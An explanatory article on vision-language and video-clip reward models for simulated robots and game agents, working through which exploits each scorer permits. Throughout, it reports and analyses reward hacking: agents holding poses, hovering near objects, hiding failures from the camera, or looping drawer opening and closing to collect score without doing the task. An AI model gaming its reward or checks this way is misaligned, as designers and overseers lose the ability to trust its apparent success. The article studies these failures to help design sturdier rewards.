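# Video-Language Rewards and Single-Frame Rewards for Embodied Agents: Which Exploits Each Allows

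## How images and clips are scored against a sentence, and what counts as an exploit

A vision-language reward is a score, computed by a neural network, for how well an agent's camera images match a sentence that describes a task, such as "milk a cow" or "open the drawer". The agent, which may be a game character or a simulated robot, learns by trying to raise the score. Researchers like these rewards because writing rewards by hand takes a lot of work, and for some tasks nobody has a good idea how to do it. But an agent can get a high score without finishing the task. Some scorers look at a single image, and an agent can sometimes score well on these by holding a pose that looks right. Others look at a short video, and how much this helps depends on details of the scorer that are easy to overlook.

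### From trial and error to a similarity score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (here a camera frame), picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting a little less. Only this sum guides training, so if two behaviours earn the same sum, the algorithm does not favour the one the designer intended.

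In a simulator, the designer can often compute a reward from the internal state. For a humanoid that should stand up, the reward can be the height of its centre of mass. Kneeling or sitting in the lotus position has no formula that simple, so the designer may instead get the reward from a model trained on pictures and text.

The best known of them is CLIP, from 2021. It has an image encoder, which maps a picture to a vector called an embedding, and a text encoder, which maps a sentence to an embedding of the same length. The two networks learn together from many captioned pictures by contrastive training, which pulls the embedding of each picture towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of the other pictures' captions. After enough pairs, the embedding of a photo of a dog is close to that of the text "a dog". This training matches pictures with captions and doesn't measure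 success, so whether somebody in the picture finished what they were doing mostly doesn't matter.

To measure how near two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are, one usually takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The dot product $a \cdot b$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine divides this by the product of the vectors' lengths. For $a = (3,4)$ and $b = (6,8)$, the dot product is 50 and the lengths are 5 and 10, so the cosine is 1, because both vectors point the same way. If $b$ doubles, the dot product rises to 100 and the cosine stays at 1. Some scorers use the raw dot product, so their scores also depend on embedding length. For embeddings of length 1, the two measures are the same.

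A frame scorer rates one image against a text. With $o_t$ for the frame at time $t$ and $g$ for the text, the reward is

$$r_t = f(o_t, g)$$

A clip scorer rates a sequence of frames. Its window, the set of recent frames that it reads at one time, has length $W$:

$$r_t = F(o_{t-W+1}, \ldots, o_t, g)$$

When $W = 1$, the second formula reduces to the first. Two moments that look identical earn the same reward under $f$, whatever the agent did between them, but can earn different rewards under $F$.

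MineCLIP, which scores play in Minecraft, and RoboCLIP, which gives a robot a single score for a whole episode, are both clip scorers. Many newer clip scorers are generative models that take in frames and a question and answer in words, with a yes or no or a percentage, instead of comparing embeddings. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) builds one that receives the first frame of the episode, the latest few frames and its own previous estimate of progress. These inputs depart slightly from the formula for $F$, but the model still scores a window of frames.

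### High score, low success

An exploit is behaviour learned in training that scores high on the learned reward without doing the task. Recognising one requires a second measure of success, the true reward, which is taken from the simulator's state or from human judges. The learned reward is only a proxy for the true reward, so the test for exploits is to compare the two after training has run.

| Learned reward after training | True reward | What happened |
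|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent learned the task |
| High | Low | The agent found an exploit |
| Low | Low | The score gave too little guidance, or the learner was too weak |
| Low | High | The scorer misses real successes |

We can reasonably judge whether a score is high by comparing it with the score that the same scorer gives to someone doing the task properly. An exploit is static if the agent holds a pose, a view or an arrangement of objects, and it is a motion exploit if the agent repeats or imitates a movement that the scorer rewards as if it were the task.

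Schroeder and colleagues distinguish the failures in the third row of the table, which they call "signal-limited", from those in the second, though people often group the two together. In their examples, a robot hovers near an object or repeatedly taps a handle while the predicted progress stays low. This isn't an exploit, because the agent receives almost no reward for it, even though it looks like reward gaming on video.

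An agent can also fail because it is a weak learner, even if its reward is sound. Training the same agent on the true reward tests for this. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, on four tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Success peaked at around 60 to 80% even with the true reward, so a learned reward that gets an agent to 60% on these tasks may have nothing wrong with it.

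The same team also shows a clear example of an exploit. They used Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to judge from video whether a robot arm had put a nut in place. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model gave reward before the task was complete, and the agents learned to collect that reward and stop.

A high score for a clip in which the task is not being done is a false positive. It can lead to an exploit, but it is not one until an agent has sought it out. For a task in which the arm must pick up a can and place it, Gumbsch and colleagues cut demonstrations into clips and found that, before any training, the model classified 26.1% of the unfinished ones as successes. They then had a second model rewrite the instruction until the false positives on these clips fell to zero. This also reduced the share of real successes that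 the scorer recognised from 100% to 68.8%, but agents trained on the stricter score still did better. *VLAW* (2026) applies a similar fix to a scorer that reads 16 frames. It counts a clip as a success only if the model puts more than 0.8 probability on "yes", because the plain yes-or-no answer was too optimistic.

Missing a third of the successes is worthwhile if it avoids false rewards, which do more damage according to *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's analysis, a missed success makes the agent underestimate its prospects, but this does not worsen the bound on how far the policy can fall short of the best one. A false reward makes the agent overestimate its prospects and loosens the bound. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with artificial false positives lost more performance than agents trained with artificial false negatives. In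 the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents also settled on the easiest rewarded action, such as moving in one direction, and neglected the harder ones.

An agent can exploit a scoring error only if it can steer towards that error with its own actions. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) is about scores that change when the instruction is reworded. These changes are bad for learning, but the robot cannot exploit them because it does not choose the wording.

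### CLIP as a reward for poses

The usual baseline for frame scorers is VLM-RM, which Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues introduced in October 2023 in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They used an off-the-shelf CLIP model as the only reward for a simulated humanoid. At every step, the program renders an image of the body and CLIP embeds it. The reward is the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding of a prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Training took 10 million steps, in episodes of 100.

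Most of these tasks have no true reward in the simulator, so one author judged the results by watching them. For each task, the team picked the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four random seeds, and this author labelled 100 trajectories. A trajectory counted as a success if the robot did the task for at least half of the time steps. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and crossed arms.

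The evidence is weak because there was only one rater, who was also an author, and Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol might be biased. But the test was fairly tough in one respect, because it used the checkpoint with the highest learned reward, which is how one would look for an exploit. On five tasks, that checkpoint did what the prompt asked.

Success on the kneeling task depended on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, 36% of trajectories succeeded. More realistic textures raised that to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Success depended even more on the size of the CLIP model. The success rate was 0% with three smaller models and 100% with the largest public one, over two seeds.

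Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) write in *VLM-RM*, a post on the website of the research organisation FAR AI, that they were "somewhat surprised" to find little evidence of reward hacking. In preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, they did see behaviour that looked like reward hacking, but it "entirely went away" with bigger models. They don't describe the behaviour any further, so although the observation is first-hand, it is hard to conclude much from it.

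The paper also compares CLIP's scores with human labels on a fixed set of images, but this comparison could miss exploits specific to the smaller models. It uses a distance called EPIC, which for tasks like these depends only on the correlation between score and label. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. But the images came from a training run with the largest model. If a small CLIP model gave a high score to some wrong pose, an agent trained with the largest model might never have taken that pose, so the set would not include it.

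The tasks with 0% are ambiguous in the same way. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. If they are right, a robot would get nearly the full score just by standing, which would be a static exploit. Checking this would require comparing its score with that of a robot whose arms are actually crossed. For standing on one leg, they suggest that the simulated robot's round feet may make the pose physically impossible.

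### Why a pose hides the problem

More fundamentally, VLM-RM provides so little evidence about static exploits because a task such as kneeling requires the agent to hold still in the right pose. Stillness that would otherwise reveal a frame scorer's weakness is correct behaviour here. An agent can cheat only by finding a wrong pose that CLIP scores as correct, so a better scorer allows fewer exploits. That fits the observation that the odd behaviour disappeared as the scorer got larger.

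For the prompt "run", a frame scorer correctly gives a high score to a photograph of a runner in mid-stride. But a robot that freezes in mid-stride, or balances in a similar pose, can collect that score at every step without going anywhere. A larger CLIP may not help, because a single frame doesn't show whether the robot is moving. *RLZero* (2024) includes prompts like this in a comparison of image and video scorers on one simulated walker.

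"Open the drawer" lies in between. An open drawer is visible in a still image, so a frame scorer can in principle recognise success. The risk is that a gripper resting on the handle of a closed drawer also looks a lot like one opening it. Engineers often avoid this by describing the result instead of the action. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) still uses CLIP on single frames, because it takes about five milliseconds per frame, and gives it the goal "The cabinet drawer is fully open". This works well for drawers, but there is no equivalent description for running, because no still image shows that somebody has run.

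Rocamonde and colleagues considered only tasks defined by a goal state, and suggested video encoders for other tasks. They left open how well such rewards hold up when an agent optimises hard against them, which *CriticHack* (2026) studies.

### Does a bigger model settle it?

In December 2023 a team at Google DeepMind reported much the same trend with size. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also took CLIP models without fine-tuning them to the environment, but paid the agent differently. They compared each frame with the goal text and with a list of other possible goals $l'$, and turned the similarities into a probability:

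$$p = \frac{\exp(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau)}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders, $l$ is the goal, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates close candidates. The agent gets a reward of 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold, so a frame has to match its goal clearly better than the rival goals. The episode then ends, so the agent cannot keep earning reward by staying in front of a good view.

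The tasks were finding, lifting and placing objects in a simulated house, and opening apps on an Android phone. As the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the rewards became more accurate on recorded play and the agents became more successful by the true reward. Prompts that described a screen worked better than prompts with the verb "open". Baumli and colleagues say hacking would have shown up as the true reward falling while the learned one kept rising, and they saw none within their training budget. Longer training would also give the agents more time to find an exploit. Their description is narrower than the test above, because the agents with the nut found an exploit without ever having succeeded at the true task.

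Those results are from 2023, and later work has not supported the hope that larger models would prevent hacking. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (2024) reran VLM-RM with the largest CLIP on a simulated dog, and human judges did not accept the result as "a dog standing", even though that is a pose task. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on judging videos of real robots. The most accurate was a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, ahead of much larger general models. But accuracy on recordings does not guarantee robustness. When Gumbsch and colleagues used the same model as a reward in MetaWorld, agents learned almost nothing.

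Schroeder and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using each of several models as the only source of reward. Agents reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5, 5 with Gemini 3 Pro, and 24 with the team's own, far smaller model, SOLE-R1. With the two larger models, the typical failure was an exploit in which predicted progress was high but true success was near zero. The team also reviewed 100 rollouts and sorted the failures by hand. They attributed 42% of failures under GPT-5 to false detections of success, compared with 9% under SOLE-R1. Because they were comparing their own system with its rivals, the exact percentages deserve some caution, though the gap is wide.

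Exploits became much more common when they weakened their own model by retraining it on videos of near-perfect performances, some of them partly reversed, without the genuine failures. Robots hovered near the target object, lined themselves up with it, or hid the failure from the camera, and the model scored this as progress even though it received several frames as input.

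## What scoring a clip can rule out in principle

We can work out some of the reasons why a scorer that reads several frames can still reward hovering with simple arithmetic, without training anything. For each kind of score, we can work out which behaviour would earn a perfect learner the most reward. This doesn't predict what a real agent will do, but if that behaviour isn't the task, better learning leads away from the task. The scores in the examples below are invented to keep the sums easy. The reward is a level reward throughout, meaning that the agent receives the current score at every step.

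### One frame at a time

Over an episode of $T$ steps, an agent with a frame scorer collects

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(o_t, g) \;\le\; T \cdot \max_{o} f(o, g)$$

where the maximum runs over all frames that the agent can reach. An agent that takes $k$ steps to reach the best frame and then stays there loses something only during those $k$ steps. In a long episode this loss hardly matters, so the best plan is to go to the best-scoring frame and stop.

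Suppose each stride of a running robot spans four frames, which score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 for the prompt "a robot running". Running then earns an average of 0.725 per frame, while holding the pose from the first frame earns 0.9.

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a simulated humanoid and concludes that agents cannot learn rhythmic movements from single-image scores. That is a little too strong, because there are many poses a body cannot hold. If the robot falls over whenever it tries to freeze in mid-stride, the best it can do is return to that frame as often as possible. Rocking between the 0.9 frame and a neighbouring 0.7 frame earns 0.8 per step, which is still more than running earns. If rocking is also impossible, and no stable pose scores above 0.725, running scores highest. So a frame scorer can produce movement, and occasionally the right movement,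 but only when the easier alternatives are physically impossible.

### Averaging the frames changes nothing by itself

The simplest clip scorer runs an image encoder on each of the $W$ frames in the window and averages the resulting embeddings $v_1, \ldots, v_W$. If it then compares the average with the text embedding $g$ by a plain dot product, the score is

$$\left(\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W} v_i\right)\cdot g \;=\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W} \left(v_i \cdot g\right)$$

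The right-hand side is the mean of the $W$ frame scores, so a clip of the robot frozen in mid-stride scores 0.9 and a clip of whole strides scores 0.725, as before.

The totals over an episode also agree. Each frame, except those near the beginning and end, falls into $W$ successive windows and contributes $1/W$ of its score to each, so it counts once overall. Averaging spreads a frame's reward over the next few steps but doesn't change how behaviours rank, except for small effects at the two ends of the episode. The static exploit therefore works as before, even with a longer window.

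The same holds if the program first scales every frame's embedding to length 1. The right-hand side is then the mean of the frames' cosines with the text (up to the fixed length of $g$). It also holds if a linear layer follows the averaging. A nonlinear layer there breaks the equality, and real systems may have one. MineCLIP, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *MINEDOJO*, has two adapter layers between pooling and the comparison with the text, so its averaging variant need not reduce exactly to a mean of frame scores.

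A system can also lose the order of the frames after a video model has read it. Luo and colleagues use a video model to score clips of 64 frames. They then train a second, cheaper function $f$, which rates a single state of the robot's body, so that its average over a clip ranks clips the way the video model does. Whatever the video model noticed about order now has to fit into one number per state. An agent that received $f$ directly as its reward would again do best by finding the top-rated state and staying there, and Luo and colleagues do warn against using it that way. Their reward compares the agent's state $s$ with states $s'$ from the ten best-scoring sequences so far:

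$$r(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log \sigma\big(f(s) - f(s')\big)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This reward still rises whenever $f(s)$ rises, so taken alone it is highest at the same state as $f$. But the curve flattens once the agent's state rates higher than the reference states, so further increases in $f(s)$ add less reward. The main protection against freezing has to come from another source, which in this system is the simulator's own task reward. For running, that reward depends on forward speed.

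### Dividing by the length gives a bonus for variety

Many scorers use the cosine instead of the plain dot product, which looks like a detail. But if the cosine comes after the averaging, it changes which behaviour is best. Let the text embedding and all frame embeddings have length 1, and write $\bar v$ for the average of the frame embeddings. Then

$$\cos(\bar v, g) = \frac{\text{mean of the frame scores}}{\|\bar v\|}$$

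If all the frames are identical, $\bar v$ has length 1, and dividing by that length leaves the score unchanged. If the frames differ, their embeddings point in different directions and partly cancel, so $\bar v$ has length less than 1, and dividing by it raises a positive score. Of two clips with the same positive mean frame score, the one with more varied frames therefore gets the higher clip score.

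Suppose two poses have the embeddings $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and a text has the embedding $g = (0.707, 0.707)$. Each pose alone has a cosine of 0.707 with the text. A clip that contains both poses equally often has an average embedding of $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a cosine of 1 with the text.

| Clip | Average, then dot product | Average, then cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Only pose $a$ | 0.707 | 0.707 |
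| Only pose $b$ | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Alternating $a$ and $b$ | 0.707 | 1.0 |
| First half $a$, second half $b$ | 0.707 | 1.0 |
| First half $b$, second half $a$ | 0.707 | 1.0 |

A scorer that is insensitive to frame order can still disfavour holding a pose. This might help with a prompt such as "pick up the cup and drink", where no single frame shows everything the prompt mentions. An agent that holds the cup motionless would get only the score for matching half the prompt.

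The protection disappears if a single frame matches the whole text. A third pose with the embedding $(0.707, 0.707)$ would score 1.0, the maximum for any clip, for as long as the agent held it. The bonus is also small when the frames look alike, as neighbouring frames of a video usually do. The squared length of $\bar v$ equals the average similarity over all pairs of frames, including each frame paired with itself. If any two different frames in a 16-frame clip have a cosine of 0.95, the length is about 0.976, and dividing by it raises the score by only 2.4%. A moving agent with a mean frame score of 0.29 would then get 0.297, still less than an agent frozen in a frame that scores 0.30.

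Window length matters here, unlike with the dot product, because the agent gets the bonus only if the different frames fall within the same window. If the agent holds each pose for 100 steps before switching, most 16-frame windows contain a single pose and score 0.707.

The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the variety is relevant to the task. An agent with a first-person camera might earn it by swinging the view between two objects that each match part of the prompt. Making stillness less rewarding would then have created a motion exploit.

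The last two rows of the table show a more serious weakness. They contain the same frames in opposite order but get the same score, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Fan and colleagues describe average pooling as "agnostic to the temporal ordering", and no layer placed after the average can recover the order. A scorer that uses it therefore gives a video of a drawer opening the same score as that video played backwards.

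### Why the best behaviour ends in a loop

An order-sensitive scorer can give a clip and its reversal different scores, so the formulas for averages no longer apply. Graph theory still gives a general result about which behaviour earns the most.

Suppose an environment has finitely many states and no randomness, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The clip score depends on the last $W$ frames, so we can define an extended state that includes both the environment's state and those frames. The reward then depends only on the current extended state and the agent's next action. The number of extended states is finite but can be enormous. With 1,000 ordinary states, four actions and a window of 16 frames, there could be about a trillion, because there are $4^{15}$ ways to choose the 15 actions between the frames.

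We can represent each extended state as a point and each action as an arrow to the next point, labelled with its reward. A behaviour is then a walk along the arrows. Because there are finitely many points, a long enough walk must revisit one, which completes a loop. If we cut out that loop, join the ends and repeat until no loops remain, we split the walk into loops and a leftover path that visits no point twice. The leftover path has fewer steps than there are points, so its share of a very long walk shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the walk's average reward is therefore a weighted average of the loops' average rewards, which can't exceed the largest of them.

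So no behaviour has a better long-run average than walking to the best loop and repeating it for ever. For a loop $C$ with $|C|$ steps, the quantity that counts is its mean reward:

$$\mu(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{e \in C} r(e)$$

The best possible long-run average is the largest $\mu(C)$ among the loops that the agent can reach. Karp (1978) showed how to compute the smallest mean of any cycle in a graph, in time proportional to the number of points times the number of arrows. Reversing the sign of every reward lets the same method find the largest. For decision processes, Zhong and Ye (2026) state in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that an agent under a fixed policy ends up repeating a cycle, and that its long-run average is the mean reward of that cycle. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same cutting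 argument to show that an optimal loop never needs to pass through a state twice. None of these papers is about video rewards, but applying them to a clip scorer only requires adding the frames to the state.

Standing still is also a loop, one step long, because the extended state stops changing once copies of one frame fill the window. Static exploits, motion exploits and the proper way of doing a repetitive task are therefore all loops, and can be compared by their mean reward. A perfect learner ends up with whichever has the highest mean.

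In a walking task, the designer wants the agent to repeat a loop, because walking is one good stride after another, at least if the camera follows the robot over ground that looks the same everywhere. If clips of proper strides score higher than any other clips the agent can keep producing, walking earns more than freezing or any other loop. The agent could still exploit the reward with an easier loop that looks the same on camera, such as marching on the spot in front of a plain background.

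Opening a drawer is a different kind of task because once the drawer is open, there is no more opening to film. To earn the score for an opening clip again, the agent has to close the drawer first.

### Opening a drawer for ever

Suppose clips of the drawer opening score 0.8 and clips of it standing open score 0.6. This gap is plausible for the prompt "open the drawer", since the prompt names an action and the second kind of clip shows none. The designer wants the robot to open the drawer and leave it open, which earns 0.6 per step in the long run. The robot could instead open and close the drawer forever. If both movements take equally long, this earns the average of 0.8 and the score for closing, which is more than 0.6 whenever closing scores above 0.4.

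| Score of closing clips | Average for opening and closing | Average for leaving it open | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.6 | Opening and closing for ever |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.6 | Leaving it open |

The scorer with 0.7 in this example is sensitive to order, since it rates opening above closing, but it doesn't rate closing low enough to stop the agent from opening and closing the drawer indefinitely. It would still pass a test that only checked whether the model scores the correct clip above its reversal.

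More generally, let opening take $m$ steps and score $p$, let closing take $n$ steps and score $q$, and let the open drawer score $h$. The loop beats leaving the drawer open if

$$m\,(p - h) \;>\; n\,(h - q)$$

The left side is what the agent gains while opening, compared with doing nothing, and the right side is what it loses while closing. With equal durations and the scores above, the threshold for $q$ is 0.4.

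The agent partly controls the durations, which weakens the protection. If closing scores 0.3 but the robot takes 150 steps to open the drawer and 50 to push it shut, the loop averages $(150 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.3)/200 = 0.675$, which again beats 0.6. The window limits this exploit, because a drawer that moves very slowly hardly moves within 16 frames, and clips of it should score more like clips of a stationary drawer.

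These sums leave out the clips in which the drawer changes direction. With a 16-frame window, 15 clips at each turn contain some of both movements. In a 200-step loop, that is 30 clips out of 200, so they can shift the average a little. They matter much more for quick movements that barely fill the window, where one would have to know how the scorer rates a clip in which the drawer both opens and closes.

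An order-blind scorer does badly on this task whenever it rates movement above stillness. If closing the drawer shows the same frames as opening it, in reverse, then $q$ equals $p$, and the loop outscores holding still whenever $p$ is larger than $h$, whatever the durations. This can't happen with averaging and a plain dot product if the open drawer is the highest-scoring single frame, because the mean of several frame scores can't exceed the highest of them. It can happen with averaging and a cosine, so the bonus for variety that helped against holding a pose can also reward the agent for closing the drawer it has opened.

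Leaving the drawer open is static behaviour, but it isn't an exploit, because the task is done. A static exploit exists if a still scene in which the task isn't done scores higher. For example, if a gripper resting on the handle of the closed drawer scores 0.65, resting there beats both the open drawer at 0.6 and the loop at 0.55. So a scorer can separate opening from closing very well and still have a static exploit. To remove it, the scorer has to score still scenes more accurately.

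### Movement, and the direction of movement

Whether an exploit is static or uses motion depends on how much the encoder's score rises for the movement in the prompt, compared with how much it falls for the movement that undoes it, both measured from the best still scene. The drawer example suggests that asking only whether the encoder reads motion is too coarse.

If the score doesn't rise for movement, the agent does best by standing still, and whether this is harmless depends on which still scene scores highest. If the score rises for movement but hardly falls for the reversed movement, the agent does best by repeating the movement. Repetition suits running, but not opening a drawer, which only needs to be done once. For a task like that, the encoder must also score undoing the task clearly below the finished state, and the finished state must score higher than every unfinished scene the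 agent could hold.

Running requires less of the encoder, because a runner doesn't have to undo a stride before taking the next one. An encoder that can't distinguish forwards from backwards might still prevent freezing, though a robot could score well by running backwards. Good results on walking and running are therefore weak evidence of how the same scorer would do on drawers.

### Where the argument stops

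All of this concerns the best long-run behaviour, which training may never reach. Even an exact planning algorithm can take very long to find the best loop. Zhong and Ye construct deterministic environments, with at most four actions per state, in which Howard's policy iteration, a standard method, needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of states. For nearly all of that time, its policies earn less than half of the best possible average. These are worst cases built for a proof, and a related method that changes one action at a time avoids the problem. But they show that a learner may not reach the best loop within its budget, even though one exists.

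Limited exploration can keep an agent from exploiting a bad scorer, for similar reasons. Suppose closing the drawer scores 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.4, so the endless loop beats leaving the drawer open. An agent standing in front of the open drawer still has to accept 0.5 instead of 0.6 while it closes the drawer, before it gains anything. If it only tries small departures from what it already does, it will see its reward drop and go back. If closing scores 0.7, its reward rises from the first step.

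The length of the episode matters for the same reason. Suppose each movement takes 100 steps and closing earns 0.5 per step. In a 200-step episode, opening the drawer and leaving it open earns 140, while opening and closing it earns 130. In a 300-step episode, the agent has time to open the drawer again, which brings the loop's total to 210, compared with 200 for leaving the drawer open. Luo and colleagues report that MetaWorld episodes last 500 steps, which would leave room for several repetitions. Discounting, which counts later rewards less, also shifts these comparisons.

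The agent also needs to know where it is in the loop. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that policies that depend only on the current state do as well as any others for long-run averages, but here the current state includes the last $W$ frames. A policy given only the latest image may be unable to tell whether a half-open drawer is opening or closing, in which case it can't reliably carry out a loop that needs different actions for each.

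*On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) summarises the standard theory, which says that a fixed rule can still achieve the best long-run average in an environment with randomness. The agent then keeps returning to some set of situations in a varying order rather than repeating an exact loop. For example, a robot might open and close the drawer at irregular intervals, with failed grasps in between. The comparison of averages works the same way, but must now include the failures.

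Ending the episode on success removes the drawer loop, because the agent never gets the chance to close the drawer. But this requires a reliable way of detecting success, and if the level reward is positive, it gives the agent a reason to avoid success. Opening the drawer in 100 steps earns 80, while resting on the handle at 0.65 for all 500 steps earns 325. The agent therefore does better by never opening the drawer, unless success brings a bonus of at least 245.

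## What video encoders read from a clip

The drawer example took the scores for opening and closing as given. In practice, these scores come from an encoder trained on recorded videos and their captions. Such an encoder can receive sixteen frames in the right order and still score the clip nearly the same as one good frame. Unlike plain averaging, many encoders have layers that could use the order, but their training does little to make them use it.

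### How far one frame gets

In 2022 two teams tested how much of the standard video-text tests a model can pass without temporal information. Lei, Berg and Bansal trained a model called Singularity on one random frame per video (*Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*). At test time it receives several frames from each video but not their order. They also built a version with two extra layers that trains on four frames and receives their order.

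The main test is retrieval, in which the model must find the video that matches a sentence. The table shows the percentage of sentences for which each version ranked a matching video first. Both versions were pre-trained on about 5 million images and videos.

| Test set | Trained on one frame | Trained on four ordered frames |
|---|---|---|
| MSRVTT (YouTube videos) | 36.8 | 39.9 |
| DiDeMo (Flickr videos) | 47.4 | 49.2 |
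| ActivityNet Captions (longer YouTube videos) | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| Something-Something v2, objects named | 36.4 | 44.1 |
| Something-Something v2, objects removed from the text | 42.0 | 77.0 |

On the first three sets, the extra frames hardly help. With 17 million training examples the gap shrinks further, and on DiDeMo the one-frame version scores slightly higher. Something-Something v2 consists of short videos of people doing simple things with objects. The sentences in the last row name only the action, as in "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", and the one-frame version falls 35 points behind on them. Only 12 of the 2,088 videos match each sentence, so it still does far better than chance. A few still frames therefore show quite a lot about an action even when the text names no object.

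Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, went further and limited their model to a single frame at test time as well. Their "atemporal probe" takes frames from a video in random order, encodes them with an unchanged CLIP, picks one embedding, and answers from that embedding alone. In a test with five candidate captions per video, a random frame gave 84.8% accuracy. The frame the probe chose from 16 gave 93.2%, slightly more than the 92.1% of VideoCLIP, which reads the whole video.

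The probe also came close to a full video model on NExT-QA, a benchmark designed to ask about causes and the order of events. The probe scored 49.2%, compared with 49.7% for the video model and 20% for guessing. Buch and colleagues then used several probes to filter out the easy questions. On the remaining questions, the probe scored 20.2% and the video model 44.1%. The probe's score is low partly because probes were used to select these questions. The video model's score shows that it had learned something about time that wasn't apparent from the full test.

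These results are mainly about the tests. If a model can pass them with one well-chosen frame, a high score is weak evidence that it reads movement. The probe searches 16 recorded frames for the one that best supports an answer. An agent could exploit a scorer in much the same way, by searching every frame it can produce.

### Why training lets encoders ignore order

Captions are one cause. An example caption from Lei and colleagues describes a group of people playing with kites on a beach. Any frame with people, kites and sand fits it, and the verb adds little because people with kites on a beach are usually playing with them. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) points out that a caption often matches only some of the frames, especially in videos with little motion, because describing every frame would be expensive and repetitive.

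Many video encoders also start out as image models. The four-frame version of Singularity, for instance, starts from the one-frame version. Lei and colleagues mark each frame's place in time by adding a vector to it. These vectors all start at zero, so shuffling the frames doesn't change the score at the first training step. The model has to learn any sensitivity to order during training, from data that mostly don't require it.

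Sparse sampling removes some of the movement before the video reaches the encoder. Neighbouring frames look alike, so developers save computing time by using only a few. If a model reads four frames from a 15-second video, they are about four seconds apart, and a quick grasp can fall between two of them. But denser sampling alone doesn't help much. *RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee accidents and other dangers from early signs, raised the rate to ten frames per second for car crashes and found only marginal gains. Four frames were also enough for Singularity to learn the actions in Something-Something v2.

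The choice of negatives, the captions from which contrastive training pushes a clip away, probably matters more. For a clip with embedding $z_u$ and a caption with embedding $z_t$, a common form of the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(z_u \cdot z_t)}{\exp(z_u \cdot z_t) + \sum_{t'} \exp(z_u \cdot z_{t'})}$$

where $t'$ runs over the negatives. Suppose an encoder ignores order completely. It scores the right caption at 10 and each of 31 negatives at 2, because they describe other scenes. The loss is then about 0.01, and there is almost nothing left to learn. Now add one negative that describes the same two events in the wrong order. The encoder scores it at 10 too, so the loss jumps to about 0.70. It can't fall below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ until the encoder rates the right order above the wrong one.

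In *Test of Time*, Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (2023) proposed this explanation after testing seven video-text models on 180 synthetic videos. Each video shows two events in sequence, such as a red circle appearing and then a yellow one. The models had to choose between the correct caption and one with the events swapped. All seven got between 46% and 52% right, where guessing gives 50%. Six scored 87% or more on videos with a single event, so they did recognise the shapes.

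Bagad and colleagues then retrained part of VideoCLIP on pairs of real events, with versions in swapped order among the negatives. On ActivityNet videos, the model's accuracy at identifying the order of events rose from 49.6% to 85.7%, compared with only 59.7% when it trained on the same pairs without swapped negatives. The explanation works less well for Charades, a set of scripted household scenes, because training without swapped negatives already raised accuracy from 47.1% to 73.5%, and adding them gained only another 3.5 points.

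The task also got harder when the two events were closer together. They were 59 seconds apart on average in the ActivityNet pairs and 6 seconds apart in TEMPO, where accuracy reached only 66.5%. This is a problem for rewards, because a window of 16 frames at ten frames per second covers only 1.6 seconds. A swap of two events is also easier to notice than a reversed movement, because each event still runs forwards and the two may look different.

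### Opposite verbs and reversed videos

*Paxion* (Wang, Blume and colleagues, 2023) uses a benchmark called ActionBench to test whether models recognize single movements. In its verb test, the model is given a video and chooses between the true caption and one with the opposite verb, such as a book "falling" or "rising". In its reversal test, the model is given a caption and chooses between the original video and the same video played backwards. The videos come from Something-Something v2 (SSv2) and from Ego4D, a collection filmed with head-mounted cameras. Random guessing would get 50% accuracy on either test.

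| Model | Verb, Ego4D | Reversal, Ego4D | Verb, SSv2 | Reversal, SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 58.8 | 46.2 | 51.8 | 48.3 |
| CLIP-ViP | 49.3 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 53.6 |
| Singularity, four frames | 47.0 | 50.1 | 48.9 | 49.6 |
| InternVideo, retrained | 90.1 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 87.4 |
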